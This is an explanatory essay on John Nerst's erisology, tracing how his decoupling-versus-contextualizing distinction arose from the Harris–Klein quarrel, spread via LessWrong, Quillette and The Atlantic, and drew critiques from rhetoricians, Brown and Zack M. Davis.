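# How John Nerst's erisology was received and used in online intellectual communities

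## What is erisology, and what did Nerst say about why people disagree?

Erisology is John Nerst's name for a proposed field that would study where disagreement comes from and why arguing so often fails to settle it. Nerst, a Swedish blogger and data scientist, developed the idea on his blog, Everything Studies, in the second half of the 2010s. Readers adopted one part of it, the contrast between "decoupling" and "contextualizing", far more widely than they adopted the field as a whole.

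Many of those readers belonged to the rationalist community, a network that grew up around the forum LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Its members write about probability, cognitive bias and how to change one's mind in response to evidence, and they treat arguing as a subject in its own right. In *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018), for instance, Alexander warns that debate over who deserves a hearing will, if allowed, crowd out debate over the actual question.

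In *The New Science of How to Argue—Constructively*, a profile for The Atlantic, Singal (2019) gives Nerst's definition of erisology as the study of disagreement, especially "unsuccessful disagreement." A disagreement is unsuccessful if it leaves people no closer to understanding each other than when it began. Mostly they have talked past each other or traded insults. In a really unsuccessful disagreement, they drive each other further apart, which Nerst thought was disturbingly common. Two people can therefore disagree successfully without changing their opinions, as long as each comes to understand what the other means.

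The name comes from Eris, the Greek goddess of discord, who used an apple marked "for the fairest" to start the quarrel that led to the Trojan War. Nerst chose her because she gave people an ambiguous message and let each of them read it in their own favor.

In a 2021 interview on the Narratives podcast, *Erisology with John Nerst*, Nerst said that erisology was, strictly speaking, nothing at all, just a word he had made up because he could find none for what he wanted to write about. Philosophy, rhetoric, sociology and psychology each cover part of the subject, he said, but no single word covers it all the way "biology" covers what people know about living things. He had in mind popular knowledge, with its own school subject and bookstore section, more than a narrow research specialty. He came to the subject partly through his habit of reading internet forums, where he learned to recognize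 patterns in how people misunderstood each other, sometimes by accident and sometimes "semi deliberately".

Nerst intended erisology to borrow from many disciplines. Off the top of his head he named more than a dozen, including traditional philosophy, anthropology and post-structuralist theory, the largely French school that treats meanings as unstable. He told Singal that by the spring of 2019 the details were scattered over 70 blog posts and 170,000 words.

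Nerst had no evidence that studying this material helps. He said that if erisology ever became a proper field, it would be interesting to see whether training people to identify the common pitfalls made them argue better and respond less to bad arguments. Two years later he had drafted a training curriculum but not published it. One exercise was to take a news story with an obvious villain and invent a version of events in which that person looks sympathetic. He told Narratives that it scared him a little when people took his posts very seriously, because his writing was always speculation.

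### Misreading without lying

Nerst's account of why people disagree starts with ambiguity. He thinks most statements, especially abstract and loaded ones, are far more ambiguous than they seem to the people using them. One of his early posts examined how people gave the phrase "war on Christmas" different meanings depending on whether they wanted it to be true.

The process goes roughly like this. A listener dislikes a speaker, who makes a remark with two possible readings, one sensible and one foolish. The foolish one comes to the listener's mind. The listener then concludes that the speaker is unreasonable and takes this to be the reason for the dislike, though the dislike probably came first.

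For a long time Nerst could not decide whether people who misrepresent their opponents do it on purpose or by mistake. *The Elephant in the Brain*, a book by Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler, persuaded him that neither answer was right. Hanson and Simler argue that much of what people do is unconscious social maneuvering, and that the conscious mind works more like a firm's press secretary than its chief executive. Nerst adapted this idea in a post called "The Prince and the Figurehead", in which a sleazy adviser in the mind feeds the conscious self whichever interpretations are socially useful, and the self repeats them in good faith. One reader compared this to chess, where beginners have to work out which moves are legal, while experts no longer even see the bad ones. A practiced arguer may likewise see only the readings that help their own side.

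Nerst also attributes disagreement to simple differences between people. He compares individuals to separate cultures because people today grow up with such different experiences. A competent traveler expects to misjudge things and takes extra care, and Nerst would like people to take some of that care in ordinary conversation.

But advice to be charitable may not do much if the selecting happens before people are aware of it, and Nerst recognizes this. He said that if you ask people whether they should divide the world into us and them, "they will say no. And then they'll do it." He distinguishes ideas that come to mind unprompted when they are relevant from ideas that people recall only when asked. The missing experiments would have to test whether training can turn the second kind into the first.

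### The signal and the corrective

Some disagreements continue even when both people accept the same facts. Nerst's model of these disagreements divides a person's view into a main message, the signal, and a qualification, the corrective. He discussed the model with host Julia Galef in the Rationally Speaking episode *Erisology, the study of disagreement* (2019).

Suppose two parents at the same school, Anna and Erik, both accept that homework teaches children to work on their own and that it takes up evenings they need for other things. Anna treats the first statement as the signal and the second as the corrective, while Erik does the reverse.

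At a parents' meeting, Anna says the school should keep assigning homework because children have to learn to work alone. She doesn't mention that homework takes up families' evenings, because she assumes everyone knows that. Erik concludes that she thinks evenings don't matter. He answers that families are exhausted and the homework should go, but he doesn't acknowledge that it teaches independence, because that would feel like giving in. Anna concludes that he doesn't care whether children learn anything, and each now seems to the other to have denied something obvious.

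More facts won't help, because Erik doesn't dispute that homework builds independence. The two differ over which statement is the main point and which is the qualification, and neither of them has said so. If each had stated the corrective aloud, they might have found the real difference in a minute or two. They would still differ, and somebody would still have to decide how much homework to set.

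The model also predicts that people will seem to change sides. Suppose Anna talks the next day to a neighbor who wants two hours of homework every night. She may well defend free evenings. Nerst wrote that this happens to him a lot, in a passage that a friend of his quotes on the forum Dissensus (sus, in *Erisology*). People boost their own signal and ignore the corrective when they talk to someone with the opposite signal, but they may start arguing for the corrective when the other person shares their signal. If everyone in a group shares the signal and nobody ever mentions a corrective, people are tempted to defend things they don't really support, though they usually hold back for fear that others will take it the wrong way.

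sus uses "signal" a little differently, for the dominant attitude that a speaker perceives in the audience and pushes against. Critics who champion pop music, on this reading, are partly pushing back at older critics who took only rock seriously. In the passage from Nerst each speaker has a signal of their own. The wider usage does bring out a problem for anything in writing, which sus takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. An author exaggerates to counter the prevailing view, the prevailing view shifts (partly because of the book), and later readers see only the exaggeration.

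### Where decoupling came from

Decoupling began as a term in the psychology of reasoning, and Nerst was at least the fourth person to use it. Lucy Keer, a programmer with a doctorate in physics, went back over its history in Drossbucket's *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (2019). The psychologist Keith Stanovich wanted to know why some people avoid mistakes in reasoning that most people make. One of his examples is this argument:

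- All living things need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore roses are living things.

Most university students judge the argument about roses valid, but it isn't. Replacing living things with insects, water with oxygen, and roses with mice gives an argument of the same form that concludes that mice are insects, which almost nobody accepts. Students go wrong on roses because they already know the conclusion is true, and this knowledge interferes with judging whether it follows from the premises. Stanovich calls the ability to set such knowledge aside while working on a problem "cognitive decoupling".

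Stanovich took the word "decoupling" from a 1987 paper by Alan Leslie on how small children pretend. A child can treat a banana as a telephone without becoming confused about bananas, and Leslie proposed that the mind copies its representation of the banana and alters only the copy. Keer relays an objection from the writer David Chapman that if toddlers can already decouple in this sense, the ability can hardly be what separates rational adults from irrational ones, so Stanovich would need a narrower definition.

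Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and blogger, then summarized Stanovich's research for general readers. She described decoupling as the opposite of holistic thinking and speculated about a "cognitive decoupling elite" of people who do well on both intelligence tests and tests of bias. On 8 April 2018 Keer used the phrase as the title of a post, Drossbucket's *The cognitive decoupling elite*, which focused instead on what decoupling feels like to people who dislike it. Her example was Esther in Sylvia Plath's novel *The Bell Jar*, who loves botany for its ferns and bread mould and dreads physics for "shrinking everything into letters and numbers". Lack of ability doesn't explain Esther's dread, since she gets a straight A in physics.

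Nerst commented under the post that afternoon. He wrote that he was more familiar with the opposite irritation, which he feels at people whose thoughts jump by historical or emotional association instead of following logic. He thought both ways of thinking had their place and wished for less hostility between the two kinds of thinkers.

### Sam Harris, Ezra Klein and Charles Murray

He was then finishing a long post about a public quarrel between Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience, and the journalist Ezra Klein. In 2017 Harris had interviewed Charles Murray, a political scientist who co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994). That book treats IQ as substantially heritable and suggests that genes may account for part of the difference in average scores between racial groups. Vox, the news site Klein had co-founded, ran an essay in which three psychologists attacked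 the interview. Harris and Klein argued by email, Harris published the emails, and they debated on a podcast in April 2018.

Harris was one of a loose group of commentators who came to be called the "intellectual dark web" that year. They had little in common politically, but they all complained that mainstream outlets closed off certain subjects. Nerst was not one of them, though *The New Science of Arguing about Argument Theory*, a critical podcast episode from Reverbcast, places him in a part of the blogosphere adjacent to theirs.

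Harris thought the argument was about intellectual honesty, and whether a person could discuss findings on intelligence without others treating him as a racist. Klein thought it was about race in America, with its long history of claims that Black people are less intelligent, and about the policies Murray had drawn from his views. Nerst suggested that the two were partly fighting over the prior question of whether one can judge a controversial scientific claim on its scientific merits alone or must first place it in its history and politics.

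Nerst used the idea of decoupling to explain disagreement. In the part of his post that Keer quotes, a "high-decoupler" thinks a speaker can separate an idea from its implications just by announcing "by X I don't mean Y". Nerst calls this a magical ritual, after which listeners are obliged to consider the claim in isolation. Moral philosophers regularly separate ideas in this way. *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality* (Brown, 2022) gives the example of someone who opposes killing healthy people for their organs but asks whether a lottery that did so would lengthen lives overall.

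A "low-decoupler" does not accept that the ritual works, and holds that whoever puts an idea forward is responsible for where it came from and what it implies. As Nerst put it in a line that sus quotes, "Ideas come with history, and some of them with debt." This view has some common sense to it. Brown asks the reader to imagine a member of the Taliban and a lifelong campaigner for women's rights each saying that it is perfectly acceptable for women to stay at home instead of taking paid work. Hardly anyone would hear the same message from both, even though the words are identical.

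Nerst linked the two habits to occupations. Scientists isolate variables as part of their work, while novelists, journalists and politicians rely on associations to move an audience. Harris, a neuroscientist, and Klein, a journalist, fit this pattern.

Each man also broke the other's rule by following his own. Harris could say that the data implied nothing about how anyone should treat anyone else, and consider the matter closed. When Klein returned to the history, it looked to a decoupler like changing the subject in order to smear. To Klein, Harris's disclaimers looked like a refusal to take responsibility for the effects of his words. Chris Leong's restatement on LessWrong, *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, which replaced "low-decoupler" with "contextualizer", includes a lightly edited version of Nerst's summary, in which setting aside the implications "looks like a lack of empathy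 for those threatened", while insisting that nobody can set them aside "looks like naked bias and an inability to think straight".

This explains part of the quarrel, and Nerst claimed no more than that. Harris and Klein also disagreed about evidence, since the psychologists in Vox disputed Murray's science as well as his politics. Nerst told Narratives that he added the passage on decoupling at the end, as an afterthought, because he had read Keer's post a few days earlier. His blog was small, he had not weighed the exact wording, and he later felt that he had overstated his case.

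Nerst had also moved the concept somewhat away from Stanovich's. The rose problem tests whether people *can* set their knowledge aside, while Harris and Klein disagreed about whether a speaker is *entitled* to. Someone could solve all of Stanovich's puzzles and still side with Klein. Brown notes that Nerst at first described decoupling as a skill that low-decouplers lack, and revised this in a follow-up post. By 2021 he was calling decoupling a family of ideas, with the quarrel about science and politics among the more peripheral ones. He cared more about the difference between people drawn to the formal and exact, such as program code, and people drawn to the vague and sensory. He thought this difference had a good deal to do with which disciplines they choose.

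## How did Nerst's ideas spread beyond his blog?

Nerst had readers among the followers of Slate Star Codex before he wrote about Harris and Klein. In 2017 one of those followers, deluks917, began compiling a digest of rationalist blogs on the Slate Star Codex Discord, a chat server for the blog's readers. Two months in, *A Month's Worth of Rational Posts* reported that the digest had not missed a day and was averaging six links. An issue posted on LessWrong that summer, *Bi-Weekly Rational Feed*, listed Nerst's post "Erisology Of Self And Will". It is unclear whether Alexander himself ever sent readers to Nerst.

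At that stage, readers encountered erisology as one blogger's general project. In the spring of 2018, one part of it, Nerst's passage on decoupling, began to spread separately. Within seven weeks of Keer's post on the cognitive decoupling elite, two other people had restated the passage for new audiences without using the word "erisology".

### Two norms on LessWrong

Chris Leong posted *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* on LessWrong on 14 May 2018. He thanked a user called prontab for sharing Nerst's article, and said he was writing about it because neither prontab nor Nerst had done so on the site. He dropped the term "low decoupling" to avoid double negatives, and left out Harris, Klein and Murray.

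Nerst had used the contrast to explain why two men with different habits of thought could not get through to each other. Leong's bigger change was to turn it into two sets of rules for conversation. Under decoupling norms, a listener who keeps raising a claim's implications after a firm request to stop looks careless or evasive. Contextualizing norms expect speakers to consider how others will take a statement, and a speaker who refuses to do so looks thoughtless or worse.

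In the current version, Leong illustrates this with an invented statistic that people born in even-numbered years commit murder at twice the rate of the general population. His decoupler sees no reason why an adult in a free country shouldn't say so, and regards compulsory disclaimers as a soft form of censorship. His contextualizer worries about stigma and bad-faith use of the figure, and wants at least a disclaimer.

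The example is easy to follow because nobody has strong feelings about even-numbered years, but that also weakens it. Klein could point to the history of American racism, while the contextualizer in the example has no comparable history to cite and so comes across as a bit fussy.

Treating decoupling as a norm has a practical advantage, since people can agree to follow a norm for one discussion but can't change their cognitive style for it. Leong's supporters valued this. In LessWrong's 2018 Review, for which members nominated posts from that year that had lasted, the moderator Raymond Arnold (who posts as Raemon) wrote that the concept had "remained an important piece of my vocabulary". He liked having a version without the politics, since linking to an essay about race and IQ distracts from an argument about something else. The term also let him keep one part of a messy dispute in mind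 while he thought about the others. And it gave people a quick way to say that a discussion was "high-decoupling" (the older wording) and point newcomers to an explanation. Another member called the contrast one of the two major splits in norms on the site.

Zack M. Davis, who later wrote a rebuttal, asked for specific examples because he had basically only seen people use "contextualizing norms" to stonewall. Arnold offered one Facebook thread and said that most of the other cases were in threads that were hard to find again. He added that he had mostly not brought up the concept himself but had benefited when others in a heated discussion knew it. The evidence that the post was useful therefore comes from people who liked it. Their testimony is some evidence, but it can't show that their arguments went better than they would have without the term.

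### A theory of the intellectual dark web

Jacob Falkovich, who writes the blog Putanumonit, posted an essay called "The Context is Conflict" on LessWrong on 18 May. Leong recommends it for its treatment of decoupling alongside Alexander's distinction between people who see political disputes as mistakes to correct and people who see them as fights to win. A week later, Falkovich reached a much more general audience with *In-Groups, Out-Groups, and the IDW*, published in Quillette.

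Falkovich credits Nerst with the reading of Harris and Klein, then tests it by labeling sentences from Klein's reply to Harris with the kind of context each brings in. Klein's remark that people used the belief in Black inferiority to justify slavery is an association. His point that an inborn gap would reduce white Americans' responsibility to close it is an implication. Klein brings up motive when he connects the science to Murray's plans for the welfare system, and identity when he notes that the people discussing all this for hours are two white men. Falkovich reads the text more closely than most later writers did, and his analysis makes the label "contextualizer", which Leong had coined eleven days earlier, seem to fit Klein.

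Falkovich then extends the explanation from one debate to the intellectual dark web, a movement he describes as mainly "high-decoupling scientist types." He names Jordan Peterson, Steven Pinker, Christina Hoff Sommers, Bret Weinstein and Harris, who all have doctorates, and James Damore, who left a doctoral program to join Google. He writes that their critics are journalists, almost all without a background in science. When the group talks about sex differences or religion, the journalists ask which people the talk is aimed against, and the group replies that it is only looking at the data.

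He gives each side a serious complaint about the other. A decoupler thinks that a morality that depends on a particular answer about race and IQ could be undermined by the next genetics paper. A contextualizer notices that the people who praise detached reasoning are mostly white and Asian men who are good at math, and that the policies they favor tend to suit rich, educated people like themselves. Each side therefore suspects the other of presenting loyalty to its own group as principle.

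Falkovich thinks both suspicions are partly right, and here he begins to undercut his essay's opening. He says that besides a taste for decoupling, a dislike of progressives seems to unite the group, which includes Ben Shapiro, a lawyer by training. Criticism of Harris or Pinker also seems to sting less when it comes from Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, than when it comes from Klein. Douthat isn't a scientist either, so if a clash of thinking styles caused the anger, he should provoke about as much of it as Klein does, and group loyalty explains the difference better.

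Falkovich also reports a finding by Stanovich that most popular accounts of decoupling leave out. Intelligent people who decouple well do better on problems involving hypotheticals and probability, but they are as prone as anyone to "myside bias", the habit of weighing evidence in favor of what they already believe. To counter it, he suggests imagining that liberals had embraced genetic explanations of IQ, arguing that nobody deserves their genes and society owes help to the unlucky, while conservatives had attributed IQ to culture and called for a return to family values. Readers whose opinion on the science changes in this scenario learn something about where that opinion came from. Falkovich ends by asking Harris, who had said on the podcast that he knew he wasn't thinking tribally, to consider that Klein might have had a point.

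### From Galef to Dawkins

Erisology itself reached its widest audience in the spring of 2019. On 18 March, Rationally Speaking released Julia Galef's interview with Nerst, presenting it as a conversation about a potential new field. They discussed decoupling, why Twitter makes disagreement so hard, whether postmodernism has anything to teach, and Nerst's model of the signal and the corrective.

Jesse Singal's profile for The Atlantic, *The New Science of How to Argue—Constructively*, followed on 7 April. It opens with a misunderstanding of the kind erisology was meant to study. Academics use "white privilege" to mean that white Americans enjoy certain advantages on average, but many people outside universities take it to mean that every white person is privileged, and reply angrily. Singal soon turns to decoupling, which he calls "erisology at its best", and most of his examples concern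 it.

One example is the 2014 Rolling Stone story about a gang rape at the University of Virginia, which turned out to be false. Early doubters pointed to inconsistencies. Others answered that people should reject such doubts because they fed a destructive stereotype of women who invent rape claims. Singal argues that the doubters were discussing whether the story was a hoax, while their critics were discussing whether anyone takes rape allegations seriously. He finds the same pattern among conservatives who attack evidence that sexual orientation is inborn because it might "normalize" homosexuality, and among liberals who get nervous about research on the heritability of intelligence.

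These cases are well chosen to make decoupling look good. In the Virginia case especially, the people who put context first were defending an untrue story. Singal defines decoupling as removing "extraneous" context, but the two sides disagree about whether the context is extraneous. He also writes in The Atlantic of "a failure to decouple", which treats putting context first as a mistake. Nerst had told Keer's readers a year earlier that both ways of thinking had their place.

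Singal repeats Nerst's rough division of people into high and low decouplers, with scientists tending to one side and artists to the other, and rightly says that researchers could test it. In his own examples, though, liberals struggle to decouple when the subject is intelligence and conservatives when it is homosexuality, which suggests that how well people decouple depends on what the claim threatens. To find out whether there are two types of person, researchers would have to test the same people on claims that threaten them and claims that don't, and see whether their rankings stay the same.

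Nerst was already writing about "high-decouplers" in April 2018, so the idea of two kinds of people was there from the start, rather than developing gradually from a reading of one debate and then a pair of conversational norms. Leong moved away from that idea. The magazine writers returned to it, perhaps partly because they needed characters for a profile or an essay about a public feud.

Singal also presented erisology to two political scientists, who were less enthusiastic than he was. Emily Thorson of Syracuse University doubted that hostile talk online was a big enough problem to need its own discipline. She thought much of it was a symptom of older troubles such as racism and misogyny. She also argued that Twitter fights work as the participants intend, because they want to affirm who they are, often by demeaning someone different, rather than understand each other.

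Thorson's second point is fundamental, because it is odd to call a disagreement unsuccessful for not producing understanding if nobody wanted any. Nerst has a partial answer in "The Prince and the Figurehead", whose sleazy adviser shows how people can sincerely want to understand and still behave as Thorson describes. Neither Nerst nor Thorson had data on how common that is. Samara Klar of the University of Arizona cited some related evidence that people expect to dislike talking politics with supporters of the other party but often enjoy it when experimenters get them to do it.

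Readers took different things from the profile, depending on whether they focused on erisology as a field or on the contrast between two kinds of decoupler. Singal acknowledged in a reply, reposted by hdnewsplus (2019), that he had received a fair amount of criticism for calling erisology new, much of it from philosophers and rhetoricians. A blog on psychology and ethics reprinted two paragraphs of *The New Science of How to Argue—Constructively* on 25 April, covering the Rolling Stone story and the two kinds of decoupler. The word "erisology" appears once in the excerpt, without a definition.

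The contrast reached British opinion journalism in February 2020, after the biologist Richard Dawkins tweeted that one could deplore eugenics on moral grounds, but that it would certainly work on humans, as it does on cows and dogs. Many people took this as a defense of eugenics. Tom Chivers, a science writer who had published a book about the rationalists the year before, credited Nerst in the online magazine UnHerd and explained the row as one between high-decouplers, who heard a claim about breeding, and low-decouplers, who heard somebody making eugenics respectable. Another biologist, Jerry Coyne, and the magazine The Critic repeated the terms. The case suited the theory well because Dawkins had performed Nerst's "magical ritual" in the tweet itself. As with Murray, however, some critics also disputed the science, and the theory does not account for their objections.

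Chivers is one of the few people who spread an idea of Nerst's other than decoupling. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he explained "wamb", a word Nerst made up for the opposite of a nerd, and told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that many listeners would already know of Nerst.

### Links without Nerst

After 2020, the word "erisology" appeared mainly in discussions of Nerst himself. Will Jarvis put it in the title of his Narratives interview in June 2021. The hosts of Reverbcast attacked it the same year, complaining that the internet lets bloggers pass for credentialed academics once a columnist has made their ideas respectable. People used the term "decoupling" without discussing Nerst, and it later spread mostly through Leong's page.

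About sixty posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum link to that page. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it shares many members with the rationalist community.) More than a third of the links date from 2023, five years after Leong wrote the post, and the latest is from December 2025. A link proves only that someone found the term handy, but where people reached for it is informative. On the Effective Altruism Forum it came up again and again when the movement was arguing about its own reputation:

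- in August 2020, after a group in Munich canceled a talk by Robin Hanson;
- in early 2023, in threads about whether the movement knew how to apologize and about members who posted from anonymous accounts;
- in September 2023, over allegations against an organization called Nonlinear;
- in May 2024, after The Guardian called the movement "cultish".

Disputes like these are often about whether a remark was acceptable, and people outside the movement are watching. Harris and Klein were in a similar situation. Although Leong had removed the politics from the concept, his readers applied it to their own political disputes.

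Others used the idea of decoupling in more varied ways. A rationalist group in Los Angeles held a meeting in September 2019 on strategies for inducing decoupling, treating it as a mental skill, much as Stanovich had. Duncan Sabien, who writes essays on how people should talk to each other, linked to Leong's page in 2019, 2021 and 2025. In April 2024 the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok published "A High Decoupling Failure" in the newsletter Maximum Progress. The title keeps Nerst's older wording but presents high decoupling as the problem. By then Richard Ngo had linked to the concept in a spoof of Alexander's comic stories about parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, so it was evidently familiar enough for an in-joke.

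Leong later rewrote his post and published the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. In the original, he wrote that under contextualizing norms it was "eminently reasonable to expect certain contextual factors or implications to be addressed", which describes what a listener may demand. The new definition describes what a responsible speaker must consider, which is closer to Nerst's view that people who put forward an idea are responsible for its history. Leong says in a footnote that the contrast is really a spectrum, but he presents it as a binary because that is easier to explain.

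He sees dangers on both sides and favors neither. According to a summary he edited by hand, strict decoupling can at worst mean standing aside while people coordinate toward genocide. On the other side, he warns that anyone can dismiss any claim by attributing it to a hidden agenda, whether neoliberal, Marxist or far-right. He thinks that deciding when a subject is too charged for plain statement takes wisdom and can't be settled by a rule, though he wants society to keep at least some places where people can consider ideas in isolation. This is sensible, but it offers very little guidance to two people who disagree about whether a subject is too charged.

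In November 2025, a LessWrong post titled "Postmodernism for STEM Types: A Clear-Language Guide to Conflict Theory" also linked to Leong's page. Nerst had already discussed postmodernism with Galef, and Falkovich had paired decoupling with conflict theory within a week of Leong's original post.

Leong's rewritten version still opens with a quotation from Nerst and recommends his essay on Harris and Klein. LessWrong's topic page *Decoupling vs Contextualizing*, one click away, defines the two norms as ends of a spectrum of how far people present an idea together with its implications. The definition does not mention Nerst, and none of the thirteen posts filed under it is his. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization", dates from 7 April 2018, the day before Nerst left his comment on Keer's blog.

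## Is erisology new, neutral and useful?

People who study rhetoric objected that Singal's profile presented as a new science something they had been teaching for years. The Atlantic printed two responses in *Letters* (2019). David M. Grant wrote that people were free to invent "their own enclaves of thought and inquiry", but that rhetoric, a body of knowledge with the same purpose, had existed for more than 2,500 years and had been adapted to new technologies before.

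Stephen Llano, who taught rhetoric at St. John's University in New York, welcomed erisology as a call for more education in debate. He thought people argue badly because nobody teaches them how to lose. He wanted them to practice while little is at stake, as young people do in the Urban Debate Leagues in the United States.

Llano's aim differs from Nerst's more than Llano's tone suggests. Nerst wants people to understand each other, while Llano wants them to be able to live with failing to persuade anyone. Someone could be very good at one and very bad at the other.

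Singal replied that Nerst knew about the other fields and wanted to borrow from them. He thought specialists miss things: rhetoricians probably overlook some of what social psychologists know, and social psychologists some of what political scientists know. This answers the charge that Nerst ignored earlier work. But Singal didn't name anything Nerst had found by combining these fields that was missing from one of them.

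### What the rhetoricians already had

The hosts of Reverbcast say in their show notes that Nerst "merely stumbled into" ideas that theorists had debated for centuries, such as stasis theory, ideographs and the "bracketing" of social difference.

Ancient teachers of rhetoric used stasis theory to find the exact point on which two parties differ. In a murder trial, the advocates ask whether the accused killed the man, then whether the killing was murder, and then whether anything excused it. They can also ask whether the court has jurisdiction. An advocate who pleads self-defense while the other side is still trying to prove that the killing happened is answering the wrong question.

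This fits Nerst's material quite well. The prior question he found in the quarrel between Harris and Klein resembles the old question of whether a case is in the right court. Anna and Erik, the parents who disagreed about homework, accept the same facts but weigh them differently, a kind of disagreement that Roman advocates already recognized.

An ideograph is a loaded political word, such as "liberty", that people can rally behind while meaning different things by it. Nerst's post on the phrase "war on Christmas" discusses a similar idea.

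The hosts are partly right. Stasis theory identifies where two sides disagree, but it doesn't explain why each side thinks the other is dishonest. Nerst tries to explain this with his story of the sleazy adviser, which he credits to Hanson and Simler. Stasis theory also doesn't predict that Anna will defend free evenings as soon as she meets someone keener on homework than she is.

Nerst responded to his critics in a post called "A Defense of Erisology", which the hosts link to "in the spirit of generosity". He had never claimed much for the field. His blog's introductory page, *About/Start here*, calls erisology "a made-up word for a hypothetical integrated field". A reader whose work related to climate research found that page through the Atlantic profile and asked for papers to cite in talks. Nerst answered that he wasn't an academic and had none. The show notes describe him as claiming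 to have invented a "new science of disagreement", but that phrase sounds closer to The Atlantic's headline than to Nerst's own wording.

Rhetoricians do have grounds for complaint about the same page, which says that erisology deals with "actual argumentation, not the idealized type you study in philosophy classes". Rhetoric has dealt with actual argumentation from the start. Nerst mentioned rhetoric on Narratives but doesn't on this page. He seems to have known about the field but not how much of his work it had already done.

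### Whose rules?

The hosts' third example, bracketing, also bears on whether erisology is neutral. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described how people in the coffee houses and salons of eighteenth-century Europe argued as equals by setting aside, or bracketing, differences of rank. In a 1990 paper from the hosts' reading list, Nancy Fraser objected that people do not become equal by acting as if they were, because the educated and well-connected keep their advantages and others are no longer allowed to mention them.

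Bracketing sets aside who the speakers are, while decoupling sets aside what a claim is associated with. Klein's remark that he and Harris were two white men discussing race for hours is out of order under either rule.

The show notes go much further than Fraser's objection. They attribute to Nerst and Singal a set of "rationalist rules" that serve an "authoritarian social and political agenda", but they don't name any rule that Nerst wants to impose or any policy that the rules would serve. He has proposed a school subject, a bookstore section and some mental exercises, none of which seems authoritarian.

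A milder charge, that a rule can apply to everyone and still disadvantage one side more than the other, is easier to defend. If Harris and Klein both agree to leave the implications aside, Harris can still make nearly all his points, while Klein has to give up most of his. Nerst was describing this rule, not proposing it, but Singal comes close to adopting it with the phrase "a failure to decouple".

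Brown, whose essay appeared on an Oxford ethics blog, noticed the same tilt. She felt that Nerst and Chivers had "to work a bit" to avoid saying that decoupling was simply more rational. She pointed out that most people using these terms were rationalists, and that they naturally thought of themselves as high-decouplers.

Brown herself thinks that putting a claim in context can be rational. She relies on the philosopher Neil Levy's discussion of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's evidence is. Suppose a clinical trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of Alzheimer's disease. A reader then learns that the drug's manufacturer paid for the trial and will make a fortune if the result holds up. The data haven't changed, but the reader should now trust them less.

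She adds an example about framing that draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A doctor can describe an operation by its chance of success or by its chance of harm. A doctor who stresses the chance of success is probably recommending the operation, and a patient who picks up on that has understood the doctor correctly. Many psychologists, however, would call a patient who reacts differently to the two descriptions biased, because the numbers are equivalent.

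These examples support only part of what contextualizers want. The drug company's money bears on whether the result is true, and the doctor's choice of words bears on what the doctor means. Much of Klein's case, however, concerned what would happen if people believed Murray. Those consequences may be an excellent reason to be careful about what one says in public, but they aren't evidence about genes. Brown shows that ignoring context can lead to worse beliefs, but not that a claim's likely effects should change anybody's mind about whether it is true. She still considers decoupling an essential tool for ethicists.

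Nerst was fairly open about his own leanings. He told Narratives that when he finds a difference between people important, it is usually because he is at one end of it, and that he probably fails to notice many differences where he is somewhere in the middle. He enjoys problems where he knows what belongs to the task and what doesn't, and finds the other kind stressful.

Some of his readers were less neutral than he was. Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong moderator who had praised Leong's post, reviewed it at length and proposed replacing "contextual" with "jumbled", at least for people who use language for a random mixture of purposes. Leong thought people would mind being called jumbled much more than being called contextualizers. Arnold answered that this was intentional, because he did think worse of people who communicate that way. He also suspected, in what he labeled a guess, that people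 who seem to weigh context fairly might just be unusually subtle at public relations. Someone who starts with that suspicion is unlikely to give contextualizers a neutral hearing.

Others on LessWrong worried that the terms were too favorable to contextualizers. If "contextualizing" is a respectable norm, then anyone who dislikes where a discussion is going can demand another disclaimer and claim to be following the rules.

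### Relevant to what?

Zack M. Davis turned this worry into an argument against the distinction itself in *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary* (2019), a post he wrote in reply to Leong during the 2018 Review. He thinks that everyone takes context into account and that people disagree only about which context is relevant.

He starts from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who explained how speakers can mean more than they literally say. People in a conversation expect each other to give as much relevant information as is needed, and no more, so they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Grice called these conclusions conversational implicatures. If I say "I ate some of the cookies", you will conclude that I didn't eat them all, although my sentence would be true even if I had.

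Davis also imagines a guest who asks where the washing machine is. The host truthfully says it's by the stairs, but the machine is broken. The guest will be baffled that the host didn't say so, because the answer implied that the machine worked. Adding "but it's broken" would have canceled the implicature. A speaker who performs Nerst's "magical ritual" likewise cancels a conclusion that listeners might otherwise draw.

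Leong's invented statistic was originally that blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the rate of everyone else. Davis thinks whether anyone should object to it depends on the conversation, and gives two example conversations.

In the first, Della tells her Aunt Judith that she is excited about a third date with her new boyfriend, who has beautiful blue eyes. Judith asks whether she really wants to go out with him, given the murder rate. Davis roughly guesses that the risk of being murdered on a date is one in a million if Della doesn't know the man's eye color, and that learning his eyes are blue might raise it to one in 500,000. The risk has doubled, but the increase is only one in a million, and Della has already spent two dates finding out what this man is like. Judith is frightening her for no good reason, and people can see that without feeling protective toward blue-eyed people.

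In the second conversation, someone asks a filmmaker who interviews murderers in prison why so many of them have blue eyes. This time the statistic answers the question. If a tenth of the population had blue eyes and killed at twice the rate of everyone else, about 18 percent of murderers would have blue eyes. It would be hard to answer honestly without mentioning the difference in rates.

So the same true sentence is out of place in one conversation and necessary in the other. Asking whether the people involved are decouplers or contextualizers doesn't help tell the two conversations apart.

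When a commenter replied that the contrast is really a spectrum, Davis answered with two more invented characters. Geraldine belongs to a political coalition with many green-eyed supporters, and Paulette to a rival coalition with many purple-eyed ones. Geraldine demands a disclaimer whenever someone says that green-eyed people commit more murders, but she doesn't care what anyone says about purple-eyed people. Paulette does the reverse. If they demand disclaimers equally often, the spectrum puts them at the same point and doesn't show the only interesting difference between them.

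Davis added that counting how often people do something is useful only if the count measures something. For example, how often people smile probably reflects how happy they are, but how often they type the letter "q" doesn't. He allowed that people might differ in a general tendency to contextualize, but he didn't think this was obvious.

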